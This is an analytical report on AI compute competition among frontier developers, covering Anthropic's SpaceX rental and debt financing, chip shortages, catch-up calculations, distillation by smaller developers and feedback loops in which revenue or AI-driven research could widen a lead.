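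### The SpaceX rental

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows how quickly a developer can rent a large amount of compute. On May 6, 2026, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that Anthropic would get all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of power, "within the month". The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on most paid plans for Claude Code, its programming tool.

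Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100e, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Building a data center of that size would normally have taken a year or more.

The deal soon grew to include part of Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while SpaceX handed over the chips. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By June the two sites were providing about 325,000 chips, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The rent works out at about $3,850 per chip per month, or $46,000 a year. AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so a year's rent is in the same range as the purchase price, although the rent also covers the building, power and networking.

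After the first three months, either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Elon Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

The deal continued and more than doubled in value. In September, 龙 put it at up to $84.5 billion in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*, and by October it had reached $120.5 billion.

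| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full delivery | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| End of the agreements | May 2029 | Sometime in 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic expected to have all the new capacity by December. At the June price per chip, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 chips. The true number may be lower, because rental prices have risen and newer chips cost more.

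SpaceX had compute to spare partly because it was struggling to use it. Communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard for the company to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A rival cannot count on a competitor having several hundred thousand chips that it would rather rent out than use.

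Smaller developers can rent from SpaceX too. The startup Reflection AI will pay $150 million a month through 2029, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). At the price Anthropic was paying in June, that would rent about 39,000 chips.

A developer can also lose rented compute quickly. SpaceX could end its first agreement with Anthropic by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Anthropic would then have about three months to replace hundreds of thousands of chips. SpaceX told the US securities regulator in June that other customers would easily take up the capacity.

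Using rented chips from several suppliers also takes preparation. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its work among chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. A developer without such software would have fewer chips to choose from, or would need more time before it could use the others.

### Buying more than a company can afford

Rivals that want to own compute, or lease it for longer, need a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), published in August, examines how Anthropic got it. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing the program, about $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for data centers.

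Investors finance the chips by lending to a separate company set up for the deal, which buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans, and if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money from the hardware. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, so Anthropic never needs $34.5 billion in cash.

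Broadcom, which helps make the TPUs, guarantees part of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems, and it covers what is still owed on the guaranteed debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

| Part of the debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid before B | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
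| A2, repaid before B | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The difference between A2 and B is 2.75 percentage points, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's guarantee is worth less than that, because A2's lenders are also repaid before B's.

The data centers rely on a similar arrangement. Five project companies borrowed to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack leases for Anthropic. Google protects lenders against some losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Lenders to one project, Lake Mariner in New York, still charge 7.75% interest. Epoch AI's analyst thinks the rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

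This is good evidence that a developer can buy compute far beyond its means. The debt was more than five times Anthropic's yearly revenue when it announced the program, and investors put up $4.5 billion without any guarantee from Broadcom. They arranged much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue rose to an annual rate of over $47 billion in May 2026. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and others through 2028.

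Few rivals could do the same, though. Anthropic's revenue was growing extraordinarily fast, and Broadcom and Google had a reason to help, because they earn more when developers use more TPUs. A developer with slower growth and no such supplier would pay more for a loan, if it could get one at all.

Lenders may also have become more cautious since August. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as writing in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. Musk's company competes with many of those borrowers, so this is weak evidence by itself. But Anthropic's own figures also show that much depends on credit, since about $213.8 billion of its commitments are still subject to termination rights or to conditions such as a supplier finding financing or facilities.

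### Why money may not be enough

A rival with plenty of money is still limited by how many chips manufacturers can make. The large cloud companies were on course to invest $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this record spending was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

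Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares how fast the supply of compute and the demand for it are growing, measuring both in tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. For a model of fixed size, the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year.

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's newest chips alone could have produced about 20 billion tokens a second when answering fairly short requests. Estimated demand was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was five times the highest estimate, but at current growth rates that surplus would disappear in about a year and a half. For very long requests, such as those from AI agents working on large programs, the same chips could produce only 500 million tokens a second, so a shortage may already have begun.

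These estimates are uncertain because much of the demand data comes from Google's token counts and from guesses about how heavily programmers use AI, and nobody outside the companies knows how large the models are. Capacity may also be growing faster than estimated in May. By November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

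Prices also suggest a shortage. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, yet rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute under short-term contracts, about half of its compute spending. It told investors that this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under its long-term contracts. Its total compute spending rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third.

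Long contracts let developers reserve capacity that does not yet exist. Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in commitments on November 10, of which only $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). For its new dedicated data centers, Anthropic secures the space early and orders the chips only once it knows what it needs. A rival that starts looking in 2027 will find many of the best sites and much of the planned chip output already taken.

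A rival could catch up despite the shortage. Frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a rival could outbid companies that use AI chips for other purposes. But the leader can bid for the same chips, and the rival will catch up only if it gains them faster than the leader does.

### Do longer delays hold leaders back?

Large projects take longer, which may slow the leader down and give its rivals time to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to its delivery times, though it also considers four months plausible. Investors want to see whether one round of spending has paid off before they fund a much bigger one, so longer delivery times slow growth. At its past growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030, but longer delivery times would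 delay that to around 2035.

Delivery times that lengthen with scale can shrink a leader's advantage. Suppose a leader has 10 units of compute and a follower has 1. At 2.2-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes about three years. If longer delivery times add one year to the growth from 1 to 10 units and two years to the growth from 10 to 100, the leader reaches 100 units after five years. The follower reaches 10 units after four years and about 16 after five, so the leader's advantage shrinks from tenfold to about sixfold.

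The delays shrink the ratio between the leader's compute and the follower's, but they don't shorten the follower's lag. At 10 units, the follower faces the same delays that the leader faced at that size, so it needs another five years to reach 100. It reaches both sizes four years after the leader.

A follower could do better if it avoided some of the delays, for example by renting data centers the leader had moved out of or buying chips from factories that the leader's orders had helped pay for. But it could do worse if the leader had already reserved the new capacity.

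The predicted slowdown hasn't happened yet either. OpenAI's compute spending is now growing threefold a year, whereas Epoch AI expected its growth to slow from 2.2-fold a year. This is probably partly because the largest developers no longer wait to see results before ordering more. A developer that orders years ahead can keep growing quickly despite long delivery times, as long as investors keep paying.

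### How long catching up takes

How long a follower needs to match the leader's compute depends on the gap and on how fast each developer grows. Suppose the leader has r times the follower's compute, the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, and the follower's grows by a factor of h. After t years, the follower has h^t units of compute and the leader has r × g^t. Setting these equal gives (h/g)^t = r, and so

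t = ln(r) / ln(h/g)

If h is no larger than g, the follower never catches up. Unlike the time-lead formula, this one measures how long the follower takes to catch up while the leader keeps growing.

The first row of the table uses the recent growth rates of compute spending at Anthropic (the follower) and OpenAI (the leader). The other rows show how much the answer depends on those rates.

| Follower's and leader's yearly growth | 1.46-fold gap | 2.8-fold gap | Tenfold gap |
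|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 1.3 years | 3.6 years | 8 years |
| 3.3 and 3 | 4 years | 11 years | 24 years |
| 6 and 3 | 7 months | 1.5 years | 3.3 years |
| 4 and 1 (leader stops growing) | 3 months | 9 months | 1.7 years |

The 1.46-fold gap is OpenAI's estimated compute advantage over Anthropic at the end of 2025. If Anthropic's compute grows 4-fold a year and OpenAI's grows 3-fold, the gap closes in about 1.3 years. A single large rental can shorten that time considerably. If Anthropic had added Colossus 1 to its compute at the end of 2025, the gap would have been 1.17-fold and would have closed in a little over six months at the same growth rates.

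A tenfold gap is much harder to close. Eight years of fourfold annual growth would multiply the follower's compute by about 65,000. If MiniMax's spending on R&D compute grew that much from its 2025 level of about $190 million, it would reach about $12 trillion a year. So a follower that far behind can realistically catch up only if the leader slows sharply or the follower grows several times as fast for a few years.

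Delivery times add to the time a follower needs to catch up. If the follower needs two years to build the data centers for its faster growth, and its compute grows only as fast as the leader's until then, those two years are added to the time in the table. A 1.46-fold gap would then take 3.3 years to close.

The growth rates of 4 and 3 also measure spending, and rising prices reduce what that spending buys. If prices rise equally for both developers, h/g and the catch-up time don't change. But a leader with long contracts may pay a price it agreed on earlier, while its rival pays the current one. If the price rose by 30% every year for the follower alone, fourfold growth in its spending would buy only about 3.1-fold growth in compute. The follower would then need about 15 years to close even the 1.46-fold gap with a leader whose compute grows threefold a year.

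## Whether the developers with the most compute have led

If compute decides who leads, the developers with the most of it should have the best models. The table compares the five largest developers' compute at the end of 2025 with their best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The scores come from Epoch AI's data on models released up to mid-August 2026.

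The expected lag behind OpenAI comes from the time-lead formula, again assuming equally good software and tenfold annual growth. The actual lag is the time between the release of the first model from any developer to reach a given score and the release of the lagging developer's own best model.

| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (million H100e) | Best score, end of 2025 | Best score, mid-August 2026 | Expected lag | Actual lag, August 2026 |
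|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 155.1 | 161.7 | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 153.1 | 157.1 | 2 weeks | 5 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 150.0 | 162.5 | 2 months | None |
| Meta | 1.00 | 133.0 | 155.2 | 3 months | 6 months |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 146.9 | 156.2 | 5 months | 6 months |

At the end of 2025, the top three developers ranked in the same order by compute and by capability, and only Meta and SpaceXAI, below them, were in a different order. A random order would match the compute ranking at least this well about 4% of the time. By August, Anthropic had moved from third to first in capability, and a random order would match compute as well as the actual one about one time in six. Most scores have a margin of error of two or three points, or roughly two months of progress, so they don't reliably rank the last three developers.

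OpenAI, which probably had the most compute, also led for the longest time. An OpenAI model held the top score on all but 39 of the 635 days between September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, and June 9, 2026, when Claude Fable 5 took the lead. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI finds that no single model since has led for much more than three months.

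The index covers only models that outsiders can test. In spring 2026, Anthropic's best model, Claude Mythos, was available outside the company only for cybersecurity work, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Anthropic may therefore have caught up with OpenAI before June.

The top of the ranking was even closer in the autumn. In October, Epoch AI ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166. By November, the two leaders were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

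### Google

Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, but DeepMind used less than a third of it and ranked second in both compute and capability. The way Google divided its chips is enough to explain why it had no clear lead in 2025.

That doesn't explain why DeepMind was five months behind in August 2026, especially since it may have had more R&D compute than OpenAI. Part of the reason is what Google chose to release. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, every new Gemini model on the index through mid-August was a Flash or Flash-Lite, Google's smaller and cheaper models. Most of the gap disappeared once Gemini 4 Argon was out.

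Second Thoughts blames a lack of focus and argues that Google's many established products have hindered it more than they have helped. In an informal survey of coding tools, fewer than 1% of respondents preferred Gemini. Several DeepMind engineers reportedly threatened to leave if they had to give up Claude for Google's own tools. This evidence is mostly about products, and it predates Gemini 4. But test scores may make Google's models look better than they are. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology, and called November's Gemini 4 Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

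### Meta and SpaceXAI

Meta had more than half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, but its best model was 22 points behind, or about a year and a half of progress. Second Thoughts attributes this to dysfunction and frequent leadership changes, and wrote in spring 2026 that there was no obvious reason to expect Meta to produce a cutting-edge model.

Meta has since improved. It went on a hiring spree, and its Muse Spark model of April 2026 scored almost 20 points more than its best model of a year earlier, a faster rise than the frontier's 14 points a year. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own index of model performance, ranked Meta third among developers, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. The recovery suggests that Meta had lacked people and organization rather than chips. But its compute was presumably growing too, so the timing alone can't show what caused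 the recovery.

SpaceXAI's six-month lag is close to the five months that its compute predicts, but its training runs are harder to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, more than seven times as many as GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month before GPT-5 and scored three points lower. Both compute estimates are speculative, but if they are roughly right, SpaceXAI did put its compute into a frontier model and used it poorly.

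Second Thoughts reports that key staff kept leaving, which points to a shortage of skill. Compute could still be part of the cause, because OpenAI had almost three times as many chips in total and could run more of the experiments that make a final training run efficient. A company that puts a large share of a smaller stock of chips into one run would get a big model with mediocre software.

### How Anthropic reached the front

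Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and had the top-scoring model six months later. The gap in R&D compute was smaller, about 1.2-fold, which amounts to a lead of only a month. Anthropic's spending on compute also grew quickly in early 2026. The big SpaceX rental probably had little to do with Fable 5, because the chips began to arrive only a month before its release.

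Focus probably made up the rest. According to Second Thoughts, while OpenAI was in the lead it pursued plans for video, wearable devices, advertising, shopping agents and a social network, whereas Anthropic concentrated on coding agents. If so, Anthropic's advantage should be largest in programming. Lee found this pattern in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but lost by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Kan and colleagues likewise ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it poor at software engineering.

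Anthropic's models also cost more to use. In July, Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5 at $2.75 per task and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored one point lower, at $1.04. Some of Anthropic's lead may therefore come from spending more inference compute on each answer, although price is only a rough guide to compute.

### Three ways to make up for less compute

All five of these developers had at least a third of the leader's compute, but many others have a tenth or less. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, April 2026) examines three ways these smaller developers could compensate: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is usually called distillation. A method can close the gap only if it helps the smaller developers much more than it helps the leaders.

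Scarce compute can encourage invention. A small developer has good reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and a failed attempt wastes far less than it would in a giant training run. DeepSeek, for example, invented a model design that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less compute.

The leaders have more chips for experiments and can pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI's analysis therefore suggests that invention, if it favors anyone, favors the leaders.

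Other developers can copy an advance quickly. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model, several developers followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute.

Even a follower that learns the leader's methods on the day a model comes out still needs perhaps three months to train its own version, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. The leaders also copy from the followers, especially from those that publish their models. A small developer with a breakthrough would need a year or more to build a large data center, and by then its bigger rivals would probably be using the idea too.

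### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI finds distillation the most promising of the three. It takes little data, and about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude by training on its outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. Olmo 3, an openly released model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than their full-size counterparts, yet people comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5's only about 56% of the time.

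The savings shrink as the student model gets smaller. The table shows how smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored after DeepSeek distilled R1 into them. AIME and MATH consist of mathematics problems, and GPQA of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
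| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored almost as high as R1 on MATH but a third lower on GPQA, so a developer that looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate the savings from distillation. Distilled models may also do worse on ordinary work than on tests. The leaders can keep their best models private. Followers also still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model that reasons across many kinds of task.

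Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The capability scores allow a rough check. OpenAI spent 22 times as much on R&D compute as Z.ai and 42 times as much as MiniMax. With equally good software, those differences would imply lags of about 16 and 19 months. By mid-August, the two companies' best models were 7 and 10 months behind on the index. The shorter lags are equivalent to each company having about six times as much compute, and could be due to distillation, copying, their own inventions or tuning for the tests.

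### The case that a tenth is enough

DeepSeek-R1 is the best evidence that a small developer can keep up. It came out in January 2025, a month after the full version of o1, and scored only three points lower. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

Chinese developers have also overtaken some much larger American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, slightly above the best models that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI had released by mid-August. Artificial Analysis found that it scored within three points of Claude Fable 5 at about a third of the cost per task.

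R1 and Kimi K3 are weaker counterexamples than they seem. R1 appeared while developers were still working out how to build reasoning models, a time when a single idea could replace a great deal of compute. Kimi K3 may have relied on both banned Nvidia chips and the outputs of American models, if the White House's accusations are right.

DeepSeek's later models look less exceptional. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, roughly matched GPT-5 with about a seventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute, but it came out more than eight months later. If better software cuts the compute needed for the same performance tenfold a year, any developer could expect to need only about a fifth as much after that time.

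### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Each model in this table was the highest-scoring Chinese model on the index when it came out.

| Model | Developer | Released | Score | First model to reach that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
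| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 4.6 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

No Chinese model since R1 has matched its one-month lag. The lag grew during 2025 and was four to five months for the 2026 models, so the scores don't support Z.ai chief executive Tang Jie's suggestion that the gap may be widening.

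The true lag is probably longer. The table includes only each period's best releases, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for tests. Second Thoughts estimates that Chinese models lag by about eight months in real use. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found in October that the best open model matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the Chinese lag and the open-model lag overlap.

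A follower also can't take the lead through distillation or copying. Second Thoughts suggests that Chinese progress might slow too if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down.

### Separating compute from skill

Comparisons of a few companies can't cleanly separate compute from skill. Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the two statistically for the 809 models in their study, to find out whether some developers have a "secret sauce". They modeled each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, as the sum of four parts: its training compute, its release period, its developer and a remainder specific to the model. If a developer's models consistently score higher than others released in the same period and trained with the same compute, they attribute the difference to the developer.

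Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the differences in performance, the developer explained about 14%, and almost half were specific to the individual model.

Some developers used compute more efficiently than others. Microsoft's models used it about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's did so only 2.3 times as efficiently. These differences include the effects of good data and access to a stronger "teacher" model, so distillation may explain some of them.

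At the frontier, where compute mattered most, the best score rose from 30% to 85% between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, while training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. The growth in compute could account for the whole gain. Skill mattered more for making models that need little compute. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, and developer-specific and shared advances contributed about equally to that drop.

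This is good evidence that a developer can't reach the frontier on skill alone, but it can't explain how the leading developers rank against one another. The estimates imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but the margins of error are too wide to distinguish the three from one another or from the small developers. Mertens and colleagues had to use outside guesses of training compute for many large closed models. They also left out reasoning models, including R1, and did not measure compute spent on experiments.

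### A ranking or a threshold?

If developers needed only a certain amount of compute to compete, the leaders would all have at least that much, and their order would depend on other things. Much of the record fits this. From GPT-4 in March 2023 through November 2026, every model to take first place on the Epoch index came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Anthropic led for almost three months in mid-2024, although OpenAI had about 1.8 times Anthropic's compute at the end of that year. No developer with only a tenth of the leader's compute has taken first place.

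The threshold isn't sharp, however. Kimi K3 outscored models from three of the five largest developers, and smaller developers trail by four months to more than a year. Meta and SpaceXAI, with 57% and 35% of OpenAI's compute, would show where the threshold lies if both had used their chips well. The record suggests only that about half the leader's compute is enough to compete for first place and that a tenth probably isn't.

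So the parity argument has held up well among developers whose compute differs by no more than about a factor of two. But staying within that range takes ever more compute. If a rival started with half of OpenAI's compute and doubled it every year while OpenAI tripled its own, the rival would have only a tenth as much as OpenAI after about four years.

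## Whether a compute lead widens by itself

If the leader and its rival grow their compute at the same rate, the leader's software advantage eventually stops growing and its time lead stays limited. So when progress is compute-bound, the gap keeps widening only if the leader's compute grows faster *because* it leads. A well-timed contract or a rich parent company can also speed up compute growth, but a follower may have these too.

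Two feedback loops could turn a fixed advantage into a growing one. In the revenue loop, a developer with better models earns more money and uses it to buy more chips. In the research loop, a developer uses its best unreleased models for AI research, so its next models arrive sooner.

### The revenue loop

Suppose two developers rent all their compute afresh each year, spend the same fraction of their revenue on it, and earn revenue proportional to K^e, where K is a developer's compute. The ratio of their compute next year is then this year's ratio raised to the power e. If e is 1, the ratio never changes. If e is 1.2, a 1.46-fold advantage grows to about 1.9-fold in three years. If e is 0.8, it shrinks to about 1.2-fold over the same period.

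According to 80,000 Hours, frontier companies have multiplied their compute by 3 to 4 each year and their revenue by 4 to 5. Taken at face value, those rates imply that e is between 1 and 1.5. But better software and wider adoption also raised revenue, and would have done so even with a fixed stock of chips. Industry-wide growth is also weak evidence about whether the developer with more chips earns more than its rival in the same year.

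A compute lead did not widen by itself in 2026. The table combines revenue figures from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) with the spending figures given earlier. OpenAI's first two revenue figures are its combined total with Anthropic minus Anthropic's revenue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, start of 2025 | $1 billion | About $5.5 billion | 18% |
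| Annualized revenue, start of 2026 | $9 billion | About $21 billion | 43% |
| Annualized revenue, summer 2026 | $65 billion | Over $40 billion | About 160% |
| Compute spending, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 42% |
| Compute spending, 2026 | About $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate | About $50 billion planned | About 80% |

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, less than it now spends in a typical week. Its revenue caught up with OpenAI's before its compute did. In 2025 it spent less than half as much on compute as OpenAI, yet its revenue grew ninefold while OpenAI's grew almost fourfold.

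Different accounting methods exaggerate Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. When customers buy through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI books only its share, which was 20% before 2026, according to Epoch AI. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, Forkast reports. The accounting difference could explain that whole gap only if more than half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud platforms.

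OpenAI also spends a lot of compute on people who pay nothing. TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter* cites a report that OpenAI subsidises hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. Anthropic's customers, many of them programmers, brought in far more money for each dollar of compute. The revenue loop therefore favored Anthropic, which had fewer chips but a better-selling product. Investors strengthened the effect by lending against revenue that Anthropic did not yet have.

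Developers cannot quickly turn revenue into chips, however. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic CEO*, chief executive Dario Amodei said Anthropic had planned for roughly tenfold growth but grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic could not add compute fast enough. OpenAI had ordered more compute, and earlier, and was telling investors about its advantage, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. A developer's compute in any given year therefore depends partly on how optimistic it was a year or two earlier.

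### The research loop

A developer can run thousands of copies of a strong new model on its own research for months before releasing it, while its rivals can use only what is already on sale. Anthropic's engineers had this advantage with Claude Mythos in spring 2026, and Second Thoughts expected such early access to become important for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The earlier equation for software progress, in which A is software efficiency, K is research compute and b is how much harder ideas become to find, needs one change to include this loop. When AI does the research, better software also gives the developer more and better AI workers on the same chips. This pushes against b:

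growth of A = k × K^m × A^(s − b)

The parameter s measures how strongly the extra AI labor speeds up progress. Suppose m and b both equal 1, the leader has twice the rival's compute, and both developers' compute grows at the same steady rate. If s is 0, the leader's software ends up twice as efficient as the rival's. If s is 0.5, it ends up four times as efficient. If s is 1 or more, the software gap widens without limit, even though the compute ratio never changes.

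Forethought's estimates of the returns to software research, from 0.4 to 3.6, correspond to s divided by b, so they fall on both sides of that line. But if progress is compute-bound, s is close to 0 and the research loop can't run away. This limit doesn't stop the revenue loop, because that loop works by buying chips.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models rated who had led each piece of work.

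A 26% share of the work could mean only a modest gain in speed. If Claude took over 26% of what researchers used to do and needed none of their time, they could finish the rest in 74% of the time, a speedup of about 1.35 times. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

OpenAI measured how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of coding tasks for the systems that serve models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate would probably be lower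 across all their work.

In the six months before September, researchers still had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of coding and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

The research loop takes a lot of compute. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in agent costs, which is almost $6 million over a working year. At that rate, MiniMax, a small Chinese developer, could pay for about 33 such researchers with its whole 2025 R&D compute budget and would have nothing left for experiments.

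### What this does to overall speed

Researchers' own estimates of their productivity gains are much higher than any measured speedup. In March, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as without AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Redwood Research doubts that figure in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that doubling overall progress would take about a fivefold speedup in research labor. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed.

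The best outside evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4.

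In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that information is valuable, keeping it secret also helps Anthropic preserve its lead.

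Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of that acceleration below 50%. The paper models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If research compute stayed the same, labor would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with its AI labor, doubling both would be enough, and compute would account for 45% of the acceleration. On this reading, much of the acceleration that seems to come from the research loop actually comes from the revenue loop, in which revenue funds more experiments.

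Neither estimate shows that Anthropic is pulling ahead of OpenAI, whose researchers also use agents heavily and whose best model was level with Anthropic's in October. If agents speed up research equally at both companies, each will reach its next model sooner, but the capability gap between them won't change.

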